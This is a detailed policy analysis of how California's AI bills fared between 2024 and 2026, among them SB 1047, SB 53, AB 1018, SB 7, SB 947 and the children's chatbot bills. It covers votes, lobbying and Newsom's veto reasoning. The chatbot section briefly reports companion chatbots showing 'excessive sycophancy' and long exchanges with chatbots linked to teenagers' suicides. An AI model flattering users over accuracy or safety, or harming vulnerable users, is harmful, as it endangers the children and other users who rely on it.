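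Analyses can also be out of date, which can mislead senators about a bill's benefits and costs. On August 30, 2026, the Senate's final analysis of AB 1018, which CalMatters publishes, still quoted supporters as saying the bill would help ensure that companies tested for discrimination. The Senate had removed the testing nine days earlier. The analysis also reprinted the 2025 cost estimates, including the cost of audits no longer in the bill.

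Hearings leave members little time to explain themselves. When the Assembly privacy committee heard SB 1047 on June 18, 2024, Bauer-Kahan said that for most bills each side would have two witnesses with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Other supporters and opponents could give only their name, affiliation and position. The committee had 14 bills on its agenda on April 22, 2025, the day it passed AB 1018, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee had about 75 on July 15, 2025. Roger Niello, its Republican vice chair, opened that meeting by noting "a rather large agenda", according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025). He voted against AB 1018 the same day.

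Votes record only a yes, a no or a blank.

### The votes on SB 1047

The table sorts the main votes on both bills by party (D for Democrats, R for Republicans).

| Vote | Ayes | Noes | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, May 21, 2024 (32–1) | 30 D, 2 R | 1 R | 2 D, 5 R |
| SB 1047, Assembly, August 28, 2024 (48–16) | 46 D, 2 R | 7 D, 9 R | 9 D, 6 R |
| SB 1047, Senate, August 29, 2024 (30–9) | 29 D, 1 R | 1 D, 8 R | 1 D |
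| AB 1018, Assembly, June 2, 2025 (50–16) | 50 D | 16 R | 10 D, 3 R |
| AB 1018, Senate Judiciary, July 15, 2025 (11–2) | 11 D | 2 R | None |
| AB 1018, Senate Appropriations, August 29, 2025 (5–2) | 5 D | 2 R | None |

When the Senate first passed SB 1047, only Shannon Grove, a Republican, voted no. Three months later, nine senators voted no on the Assembly's amendments, even though Senate staff said the changes would "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers", according to the analyses that CalMatters publishes.

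Six of the eight new noes came from senators who had not voted in May. One of them, Marie Alvarado-Gil, had switched from the Democratic Party to the Republican Party in August. The other two, Republican Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Josh Becker of Menlo Park, had voted aye in May. Becker, whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, was the only Democratic senator to vote no.

The same shift took place in the Assembly. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) lists three Republicans, Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, as not voting on SB 1047 in June. All three voted no on the floor in August. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat from Thousand Oaks, voted aye in June and no in August.

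Becker and Irwin each had their own AI bill that year, Becker's on identifying AI-generated content and Irwin's on disclosing training data, so neither objected to AI regulation as such. Between their two votes, SB 1047 became narrower and the campaign against it grew louder, so the campaign is a likelier cause of their change than the bill's text. Another possible explanation is that members often let a bill out of committee hoping its author will fix it, and the final vote is their last chance to object.

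Six other Assembly Democrats voted no: Jasmeet Bains, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Most members from the places with the most startups voted aye, which suggests that the startup argument did not work mainly through constituents. Matt Haney and Phil Ting of San Francisco, Marc Berman of Menlo Park, Ash Kalra and Alex Lee of San Jose and Diane Papan of San Mateo all voted aye, even though Silicon Valley's best-known members of Congress had asked for a veto. Low, whose district took in Cupertino and Sunnyvale, was the exception.

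### The votes on AB 1018

Only Republicans voted against AB 1018 in the Assembly and in both Senate committees. Ten of the 13 Assemblymembers who did not vote were Democrats: Patrick Ahrens, Bains, Juan Carrillo, Blanca Pacheco, Petrie-Norris, James Ramos, Rhodesia Ransom, Michelle Rodriguez, Esmeralda Soria and Valencia. The other three were Republicans Juan Alanis, Heath Flora and Greg Wallis.

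At least five of the 13 members who did not vote on AB 1018 were not away all day, because they voted on AB 1064, the bill on AI companions for children, the same day. The Assembly then had 79 members and passed AB 1064 by 59 to 12, according to CalChamber, so only eight members missed that vote.

CalChamber's annual vote record explains why a legislator might abstain. They may be unwilling to vote against a colleague but willing to help the Chamber, and abstaining hinders a bill "just as a 'no' vote does". The Chamber gives members credit for not voting on bills it opposes, unless they were absent all day. The abstentions on AB 1018 didn't change the outcome, since the bill had nine more votes than it needed, but Bauer-Kahan could see from them that a sixth of her Democratic colleagues had doubts.

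It is harder to say whether small business arguments caused those doubts. Eight of the ten Democrats represent the Central Valley, the Inland Empire, the high desert or Orange County, where Democrats tend to be closer to business than they are on the coast. Most of those places have few frontier labs but many small employers, so the argument about deployers would naturally appeal to their legislators. However, Bains, Petrie-Norris and Valencia had also voted against SB 1047, which put no duties on small employers. Their votes look more like general caution about regulating business or AI than a response to any one claim. Irwin, the only other Democratic opponent of SB 1047 still in the Assembly, voted for AB 1018.

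When Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 in September 2025, she credited the discrimination argument for the bill's success, saying its support "reflects my colleagues' shared understanding of the need to address algorithmic discrimination", according to her office. Her colleagues may well have agreed, but Assembly Democrats were backing union-supported technology bills that year whether or not discrimination was the main issue. Three days after the vote on AB 1018, the Assembly passed AB 1331, the workplace surveillance bill, by 55 to 15, with five more ayes than AB 1018 received. The civil rights argument gave Democrats a reason to vote for AB 1018, but most of them would probably have done so anyway to support labor.

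### What the arguments won in the text

The small business argument had more influence on amendments. Its clearest success on SB 1047 was the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which addressed a specific concern about small developers. Other August changes pleased bigger companies as much as startups. Pluribus News reported that after Wiener amended the bill in response to industry feedback, Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

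CalChamber's coalition had set out its demands on AB 1018 by April 2025, and only one concerned firm size. When Bauer-Kahan dropped the opt-out and the audits, she helped large companies at least as much as small ones. The partial exemption for firms with 25 or fewer employees came last, on August 28, 2026, three days before the session ended.

The timing suggests that Bauer-Kahan was bargaining rather than changing her mind. Her committee's staff had given a good reason for rejecting an employee threshold, and nothing about small firms had changed since. She needed Senate floor votes or the governor's signature, and exempting small employers was a minor concession that could help her get both.

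The concessions may also have lost her some union support. On August 22, 2026, the Senate's list of supporters named SEIU California and TechEquity Action as the bill's two sources. On August 30, TechEquity was the only source, and SEIU California was an ordinary supporter. The analysis doesn't explain the change. Amendments that same week took state agencies out of the bill and left enforcement to the Attorney General alone, so the union may have thought too little was left to remain a source. A Democratic senator who had been willing to anger employers for the sake of a powerful union would then have had less reason to do so.

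### Counting opponents

When the Senate Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 in April 2024, its staff listed about 40 supporters and nine opponents. By October the Senate's list had 43 supporters and more than 150 opponents. Most of the new opponents were startups, and most of them probably came from a Y Combinator letter that more than 140 AI companies signed that June. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, who used to work for the Assembly privacy committee, told Pluribus News that venture capitalists had activated a network of AI companies and made the opposition look larger than it was.

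The number of opponents grew about 17-fold, but this had little effect on the Senate, where the number of Democrats voting no rose from zero to one.

Legislators did not simply count names, since AB 1018 stalled and SB 1047 did not, even though AB 1018's list of supporters and opponents was less lopsided. The Senate's list for AB 1018 of August 30, 2026 has 57 supporters and more than 80 opponents, or about three opponents for every two supporters.

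The kind of opponent seems to have mattered more. Most of SB 1047's opponents were young software companies that few legislators outside the Bay Area had heard of. AB 1018's opponents included about 17 groups of lenders, insurers and other financial firms, and a dozen health care organizations, among them Kaiser Permanente, Sutter Health and the California Medical Association. Nearly every legislator has hospitals, banks and doctors in their district, and many have known their lobbyists for years.

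Small business groups also opposed the bill, including the Connected Commerce Council, the Family Business Association of California and 12 local chambers of commerce. Ten of the 12 chambers are in or near the Sacramento area, and the United Chamber Advocacy Network also registered opposition, so one regional campaign may account for most of the chambers' opposition.

The last to join were mainly governments, and none was a small business. New names on the August 30, 2026 list, compared with the August 22 list, include Contra Costa and Ventura counties, the state Department of Insurance and an association of private colleges. Counties had a new reason to complain because the final amendments exempted state agencies but apparently still covered local governments.

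### Costs, the governor and the clock

The cost to government is a serious alternative to the small business explanation. Local agencies and the courts were each estimated to face costs of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Yet the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose job is to weigh such costs, passed the bill without amendments in August 2025. A year earlier, the same committee had narrowed AB 2930 to cover only employment. If cost was decisive in 2025, it was outside the committee, most likely in the governor's office.

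Bauer-Kahan probably paused AB 1018 in 2025 more because of Newsom's expected view of the bill than because she lacked votes. She wanted time for talks with him and with the bill's more than 70 opponents, CalMatters reported. On the day she announced the pause, the Senate gave final approval to SB 7, the bill on software that manages and fires workers, by 28 to 9. CalChamber had opposed that bill too, complaining that it applied to "employers of every size". Given that vote, the Senate could probably have found the 21 votes AB 1018 needed, although AB 1018 would have affected hospitals and banks in ways that SB 7 did not.

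An expected veto can also make it easier to vote yes, because a legislator can please a bill's supporters without having to live with the law. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the Chamber of Progress, predicted a veto of SB 1047 soon after the final votes, and some members may have expected one too. If so, the 48 Assembly votes for the bill overstated its support. The legislature never tested that support with an override, which would have required 27 votes in the Senate, where the bill had passed with 30, and 54 in the Assembly, where it had passed with 48.

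By August 2026 time was short as well. California's constitution bars either house from passing a bill until its final text has been public for 72 hours. Because the Senate amended AB 1018 on August 28, it could not vote before August 31, the last day, and the Assembly would then have had to concur before midnight. The final concessions to small business thus helped push the bill into the most crowded day of the session. *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* (Novak, 2026) reported that AB 2564, a bill to restrict the use of personal data to set individual prices, passed both houses that year but died because it missed the deadline for its concurrence vote. AB 1018 might have run out of time in the same way, although leaders usually find time for a bill they want, and the Senate found time for AB 1331 on August 31.

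### Money and lobbying

There is only thin evidence for the view, common among critics of the industry, that money explains these outcomes, partly because lobbying reports don't split spending by bill. The contributions that The American Prospect added up during the SB 1047 fight went to members of Congress, who couldn't vote on the bill. Nobody seems to have published an academic study that compares legislators' donors with their votes on these two bills, or tests which framing persuaded them. Such a study would also have to account for donors' preference for politicians who already agree with them.

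Companies thought lobbying was worth paying for. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Pluribus News that they need to be heard in Sacramento because its laws "will shape so many other states". But Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, and it passed both houses easily. Lowenthal's experience suggests that lobbying may have more influence in committees, where a few members can rewrite a bill with much less attention than a floor vote gets.

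### The Chamber's scorecard

CalChamber claims far more influence than the votes on these two bills suggest. Its *2025 Major Victories* says that all 29 bills it labeled Cost Drivers that year "failed to advance or were amended to remove objectionable provisions". CalChamber has a stake in this claim because it wants members to renew and legislators to take its labels seriously. The claim can be checked against CalChamber's own vote record, which gives the outcomes of 26 bills that carried the label at some point in 2025.

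| Fate in 2025 | Bills |
|---|---|
| Kept the label and stopped in the legislature | 17 |
| Kept the label, passed both houses, vetoed | 1 |
| Lost the label after amendments, then signed | 5 |
| Lost the label after amendments, then vetoed | 1 |
| Lost the label after amendments, then stopped in the legislature | 2 |

The claim is roughly accurate, and the record is impressive if the Chamber caused these results. But the Chamber still opposed three of the five bills that Newsom signed, AB 325, AB 858 and SB 763, so the amendments can't have removed everything it objected to. SB 7 was the bill that reached Newsom with the label. The legislature passed it over the Chamber's objections, and it became a success for the Chamber only because Newsom vetoed it.

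The record also doesn't separate the Chamber's influence from other reasons bills fail. Of the 17 bills that stopped in the legislature, only two are shown losing a recorded vote. One was SB 295, on pricing algorithms, which got 13 ayes and 24 noes in the Assembly while more than 40 members did not vote. That result could reflect the Chamber's strategy of abstention, but the legislature had just passed AB 325 on the same subject, so members may have thought a second bill unnecessary. The other 15 stopped in common ways, such as on the suspense file, on the inactive file or by missing a deadline. Those outcomes can result from cost, an author's doubts or a crowded calendar as well as lobbying.

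The Chamber does show a pattern on lawsuits. It says it negotiated the removal of a private right of action, which lets individuals sue, from three of the eight softened bills. Those three dealt with grocery discounts, car sales and water permits. Bauer-Kahan had made the same concession on automated decisions in 2024, before the Cost Driver label existed. Legislators seem more willing to give up the right to sue than almost anything else in a bill. Removing it benefits small shops and national chains alike.

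A stopped bill may also come back. CalChamber counted stopping AB 1331, the workplace surveillance bill, among its 2025 victories, but both houses passed the bill in August 2026.

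## What separated the vetoed bills from those that became law?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 he vetoed SB 7 and AB 1064, a bill on AI companions for children. By the end of September 2026 he had signed a later bill on each subject. The later frontier and workplace laws required less of the companies they covered than the bills he had rejected. Exempting small firms mattered much less, since SB 1047 covered almost none of them and was still vetoed, while SB 947 had no minimum company size and became law. Lighter requirements don't explain everything, though. Newsom signed SB 947 even though one of his objections to SB 7 still applied, and by then the unions had tied their support for a presidential run to bills like it.

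### Newsom's objections to SB 1047

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how SB 1047 chose its targets, and did not mention startups, small businesses or open models. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He added that any rule should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

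Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill would cover too many companies, but Newsom objected that it would cover too few models. A bill that satisfied him would have had to cover some smaller developers.

In his veto message for SB 1047, Governor Newsom came closest to the industry's case when he warned that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement" and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he rejected two of the opponents' other arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that a state should not regulate national security risks.

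Newsom's veto message may not fully explain his decision. Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist close to him, so the startup argument may have counted for more in private. Exactly one year after the veto, he also signed another bill that covered only the largest models.

### The working group and SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that three scholars would advise the state on frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, whose *Fortune* article had criticized the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group's June 2025 report took no position on any bill, but it favored public disclosure of safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and outside assessments.

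Wiener had introduced SB 53 early that year with only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. After the report came out, he added rules on disclosure and incidents. He could then present the bill as the advice of the governor's own experts, and his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* did so after the bill passed. Newsom could still have vetoed it as a poor version of that advice, but that would have been more awkward than vetoing SB 1047.

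SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The heaviest is to publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the framework must cover matters such as independent assessments, protection of unreleased model weights and plans for responding to incidents.

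| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, publish a redacted copy and follow it | The same |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care, and no release if an unreasonable risk remains | None |
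| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's documentation requirements and dropped its rules about what a developer could release. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the AI commentator thezvi, described the earlier bill as mostly a duty to have a policy, publish it and follow it. That description fits SB 53 but understates SB 1047, which also let the state sue a developer that had not taken reasonable care.

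SB 53's revenue threshold addressed the one part of the startup complaint that was literally true, that SB 1047 had no exemption for startups. A well-funded startup that trains a frontier model has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. Those duties are to publish a short report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules.

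In another respect, SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 was, because it has no minimum training cost. SB 53 will not exempt models as computing prices fall, as SB 1047 would have. That may eventually matter to small firms. The public should worry more that the law could leave out dangerous developers, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a model as risky as OpenAI's without having to publish a safety framework.

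### Who stopped fighting

The main difference between the two bills was the number of registered opponents, which fell from more than 150 for SB 1047 to eight for the later bill. Support barely grew.

Some companies changed sides or stopped objecting. OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic leaned toward supporting it after the August amendments. CPO Magazine, a trade publication for privacy officers, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic embraced SB 53 and that Meta at least did not obstruct it.

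The remaining opponents also changed their argument. In 2025 they complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Transformer had heard that they made these complaints mostly in Wiener's office and seldom in public. Warnings about Little Tech had faded. It was hard to campaign publicly on behalf of struggling founders against a bill whose main duties began at $500 million in revenue, and burdens on large companies have less public appeal.

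The companies also had less reason to oppose the bill. Most frontier developers, though not Meta, had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already committed them to writing safety frameworks, so SB 53 mainly added the duty to publish them. We can't tell how much of the drop in opposition came from the revenue threshold and how much from the removal of the liability and audit provisions. But the threshold can't have changed OpenAI's and Meta's minds, because their revenue was far above it.

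### Did SB 53 give away too much?

Jason Winshell of the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, has made the most detailed case that legislators weakened California's AI safety bill after industry lobbying. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that they did so partly through amendments in the last days. The Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, let companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports, removed a duty to report stolen code and weakened the whistleblower protections. Wiener indicated at a November event that he could not recall key details of the late whistleblower changes.

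The complaint about the fine is stronger than the one about redaction. SB 1047 had also let developers publish a redacted plan, so redaction was not a new concession. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers take in many times that. SB 1047's penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million for a model just over its threshold.

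The change to the reporting of stolen model weights matters most for safety. The signed law makes such a theft reportable only if it leads to death or injury. But a thief can remove the safeguards and run the model outside the developer's control, so the state would want to know before anyone is hurt. The whistleblower rules cover only employees whose work includes assessing or handling the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who sees something alarming would have to rely on older laws.

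Supporters reply that SB 53 followed much of the working group's advice and that it penalizes companies for breaking their published policies, which used to be voluntary promises. CPO Magazine ranked the law's disclosure rules among the strictest in the world, noting that European developers submit their safety plans to regulators privately, while SB 53 requires developers to publish them. The comparison with SB 1047 is also a little unfair, since SB 1047 never took effect. The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives the critics' view, but Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, which was closer to what they wanted.

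The replies are weakest on audits. The working group had recommended outside assessment, and an Assembly committee added it to the bill in July 2025. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, developers would have needed yearly audits of whether they followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The requirement was removed before the bill reached Newsom. The signed law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require anyone to check the description. Without audits, the Attorney General will mostly depend on whistleblowers, journalists and incident reports to learn that a company has broken its commitments.

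A year later, in September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that created part of the auditing system the state had lacked. McNerney's SB 813, first proposed in 2025, covers independent organizations that check AI systems, and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 covers auditors. In opposing AB 1018, CalChamber had argued that there were too few auditors to meet a mandate. Once the state has recognized a group of qualified auditors, legislators will find that objection easier to answer if they propose mandatory audits again.

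### Why Newsom vetoed SB 7

SB 7 had a narrower subject than AB 1018, covering only employers' use of software on workers and job applicants. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, and the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) reprints his message. He gave three reasons:

- Employers would have to give notice before using an automated decision system, a rule he called "unfocused" because it applied to "any business using even the most innocuous tools".
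- The bill barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input for such a system, which he thought would take away a way to reward good workers.
- The California Privacy Protection Agency's new rules already covered part of the problem, and the state should see how well they worked before adding more.

Newsom's SB 7 veto message doesn't mention small businesses either, although "any business" comes close. Industry had certainly raised the point with him. In *Veto Request* (Choi 2025), a letter, the Republican state senator Steven Choi complained that SB 7 hit "private businesses of all sizes, across every industry" and regulated low-risk software. CalChamber's coalition used almost the same words against SB 947 the next spring, so both probably drew on the coalition's earlier letters. Newsom repeated the complaint about low-risk tools but not the one about size.

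Newsom's other vetoes that month make his failure to defend small businesses in the SB 7 message more telling. When a bill cost too much, he usually said so, often in an identical paragraph about the state budget, and the SB 7 message doesn't include that paragraph. He was also willing to say when he thought a bill burdened a trade, and rejected a rule on children's menus in chain restaurants as "unnecessary and overly burdensome".

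CalChamber (2025) thanked Governor Newsom for hearing a "broad, diverse coalition". NetChoice's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (2025) had asked him to veto SB 7, AB 1064 and three other bills, noting that money from technology companies had recently helped the state close a budget gap. He vetoed three of the five and signed the other two, so the industry got much of what it wanted that autumn but could not rely on him to veto every bill it opposed.

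One of the three, SB 771, was a civil rights bill that would have made social media platforms liable when their algorithms relayed content that violated the state's civil rights laws. Newsom called it "premature" and wrote that the state should first find out whether existing civil rights laws were enough. CalChamber had made nearly the same argument against AB 1018, saying that the law already forbids discrimination by software.

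### What changed in SB 947

McNerney's 2026 bill reintroduced SB 7 without the advance notice or the coverage of job applicants, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) analysis. It was at first stricter than SB 7 in other respects. The spring version required an independent human investigation whenever software "assisted" at all with a decision to discipline or fire a worker, while SB 7 had required one only if the employer primarily relied on the software. It also completely banned using software to predict workers' behavior, a ban that legislators had softened in SB 7. CalChamber's coalition objected to both provisions and warned that any misstep would bring costly lawsuits for "even the smallest of employers".

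Later concessions narrowed the bill. By June, it again required an investigation only when an employer relied primarily on software. The version Newsom signed, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), no longer lets workers sue. Instead, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Workers can ask for a description of the data behind a firing, whereas earlier versions would have entitled them to a copy of the last 12 months of that data. The law also excludes independent contractors.

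That loss excluded many of the people whose stories were central to the campaign. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the bill's sponsor, had told senators about Amazon Flex drivers, independent contractors whom an app can dismiss for late deliveries even if a locked gate caused the delay. Both houses' analyses also describe Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer whom a computer system locked out of his office and then fired because a departed manager had not renewed his contract. He missed three weeks of pay before anyone worked out what had happened. The law doesn't protect the drivers, and it might not have protected Diallo if he was a contractor, or if the system simply acted on an expired date without producing a score or recommendation about him.

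The small business argument against SB 947 was weak by the end, even though the June text covered employers of every size and CalMatters' summary of the final bill mentions no exemption for small ones. The law requires almost nothing of an employer that makes its own decisions and uses software as one input among several. An employer that lets software fire someone risks a $500 penalty for each violation, plus whatever else a court orders, but the worker can't sue under this law. AB 1018 had proposed penalties of up to $25,000.

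### From discrimination to robo bosses

Supporters of AB 1018 had argued that software was making biased decisions, while supporters of SB 947 argued that no machine, even an unbiased one, should fire a person. McNerney warned of "robo bosses", and he argued in the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysis that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans".

Discrimination became a supporting point. In the same analysis, McNerney cited a 2024 national survey that found some automated management among 63 percent of Black workers and 52 percent of Latino workers, but only 35 percent of white workers. The federation led with a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey, which found that 60 percent of managers used AI in important decisions about workers and that a fifth of those let it decide without human input. That is about 12 percent of managers, so the practice the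 bill bans was probably real but not typical.

The supporters also differed. Of the 31 groups that had registered in favor by June 2026, 22 were unions or labor councils. The 31 included no established civil rights organization; the closest was Kapor Center Advocacy, which works on racial equity in technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had opposed AB 2930 for setting one standard across very different fields, but it supported this bill, which covers a single field.

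The labor argument had practical advantages because it applied to every worker and nobody had to prove a statistical pattern before a hearing. It also addressed job loss, which was Americans' biggest reason for concern about AI in an August 2026 Pew Research poll, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an earlier version of Johnson's article.

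But SB 947, as enacted, does much less about bias. A human reviewer who checks one firing can find a wrong date or a missing sales record. Finding that a program underrates Black workers as a group requires comparing many people, as the hospital study showed, and SB 947 doesn't require that comparison. It also leaves out job applicants, though much of the evidence of biased software at work concerns hiring. Merchant (2026) was still impressed, and in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center calling the laws "a breakthrough moment" in a field with "literally no rules of the road". The second claim is overstated, because the Civil Rights Council's rules on employment software had been in force for a year.

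### The unions name their price

In 2025, Newsom vetoed several AI bills that unions backed. On February 4, 2026, labor leaders from Nevada and other states with early Democratic primaries said publicly that he would need to be tougher on AI to win their support for a 2028 presidential run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the national union federation, joined them in pressing him. In September its president, Liz Shuler, wrote to him that nine bills on his desk were "a floor" for protecting workers.

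Newsom spokesperson Tara Gallegos disputed the premise, saying the governor had already led the state to the country's most pro-worker approach to AI, according to San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*.

Johnson counted seven signatures and two vetoes among the nine bills. Both vetoed bills concerned health care workers. One would have stopped employers from replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would have protected staff who refused to follow an AI recommendation. An AFL-CIO spokesperson said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement, so the unions had not yet given one in return for the signed bills.

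The changes made after the SB 7 veto may not explain why Newsom signed SB 947, because his third objection to SB 7 still applied. In October 2025 he wanted to see how the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions worked before the state passed a new law. Those rules don't take effect until January 2027, so he had no results to look at when he signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026. Senate staff had raised this point in April, when they asked what gap in the rules the new bill would fill.

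Newsom may have had other reasons to sign. The bill had lost much of what employers disliked, and he could reasonably have decided that a modest law was worth having without the data. Public worry about AI and jobs had also grown. Running for president didn't clearly give him a reason to side with the unions, either. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly privacy committee, told students in February that damage to technology companies would hurt the state too. "I wouldn't want to be the governor who caused a recession," she said, especially if running for federal office. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had also set up political committees to back candidates friendly to AI. The unions' threat seems to have been enough to get a mild bill signed, though not every bill they asked for.

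### Children and chatbots

Child safety was a third way to present an AI bill. AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's bill to ban offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, drew support from recent cases, including lawsuits by the families of two teenage boys who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Opponents disputed the bill's scope but not its aim.

A coalition led by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that AB 1064 was too broad. It wrote that a company could not guarantee how a general-purpose chatbot would respond and would have to shut out everyone under 18. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) said many concerns remained despite the legislature's amendments. Newsom's veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) analysis,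 made a similar argument, saying the bill's restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. His other veto messages did not adopt an industry argument so fully.

The argument was hard to dismiss because the bill's forbidden harms included "excessive sycophancy", meaning that a bot put agreeing with a child ahead of accuracy or safety, and any chatbot will sometimes do that. Bauer-Kahan's side could answer that the definition covered only chatbots that simulate a continuing human relationship, so a company could turn off those features for children and keep the rest. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign for the veto. The campaign included the advertisements, but lobbying also works by supplying arguments that a governor finds convincing.

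That same season Newsom signed SB 243, by Steve Padilla, which requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to software. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* called SB 243 and the vetoed bill "dueling proposals". Newsom also promised to work with legislators on a children's bill that would build on SB 243, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

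Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, rivals the year before, wrote it together with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. OpenAI supported it in a letter to Newsom after putting its joint ballot measure with Common Sense Media on hold. A ballot measure can pass without the legislature or the governor, which gave all sides a reason to settle. Like SB 53, the bill had the support of a large company it would regulate when it reached Newsom.

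### Three explanations

The veto messages on SB 1047 and SB 7, which supporters usually look at first when they want to get a vetoed bill signed, only partly indicated what the later laws would contain.

| Newsom's objection | What the later law did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 covered only the largest models | SB 53 kept the compute threshold and put the main duties on high-revenue companies | No |
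| SB 1047 set strict standards even for basic uses | SB 53 mostly requires disclosure | Yes |
| SB 1047 did not rest on evidence | SB 53 followed the working group's report and collects incident reports | Largely |
| SB 7 required notices about harmless tools | SB 947 requires no advance notice | Yes |
| SB 7 restricted the use of customer ratings | The restriction was still in SB 947 in June 2026 | Not by June |
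| SB 7 came before the privacy agency's rules had been tried | Newsom signed SB 947 before the rules took effect | No |

Narrower scope is the explanation that fits best, provided that scope means the duties a bill imposes. SB 53 and SB 947 both dropped rules that their predecessors had contained. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Newsom's choice between AB 1064 and SB 243, which covered the same subject and reached him at nearly the same time. He vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill, and signed SB 243. But narrowing a bill doesn't guarantee a signature. Legislators had narrowed SB 1047 and AB 1064 before he vetoed them, and AB 1018 lost most of its rules in 2026 without reaching a vote. It also seems to matter which rules are removed. SB 53 dropped liability for harm and SB 947 dropped workers' lawsuits, both provisions that worry companies' lawyers.

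A threshold that excludes small firms does not explain well which bills became law. SB 1047 had one and failed, while SB 947 had none and passed. SB 53 had one and passed, but it had also lost its liability and audit rules. A size limit is still useful before a bill reaches the governor. SB 53's revenue threshold deprived opponents of the small-business argument that had brought more than 140 startups into the fight over SB 1047, without exempting any of the companies most likely to build a dangerous model.

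**A better organized constituency.** The number of groups on each side explains little by itself. SB 947 had about 50 registered opponents and 31 supporters in June, and SB 53 had only five more supporters than SB 1047. The unions were as organized in 2025, when they lost, as in 2026, when they won, but what they could offer or withhold had changed. The position of children's advocates changed in a similar way once a ballot measure was possible. This explanation fits the timing of SB 947 best, since the bill came only a year after Newsom had said the state should wait. It doesn't explain SB 53, where the decisive change was among the opponents.

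Activists who lost in 2025 gave another explanation. They said technology companies had frightened politicians by threatening to leave the state (Wong, 2025, *State Yields on AI Laws*, Los Angeles Times). The threat may have helped defeat SB 7 and AB 1064. But the companies could make the same threat in 2026, and Newsom still signed seven of the unions' nine bills, so if fear of departures was decisive in 2025, something outweighed it in 2026.

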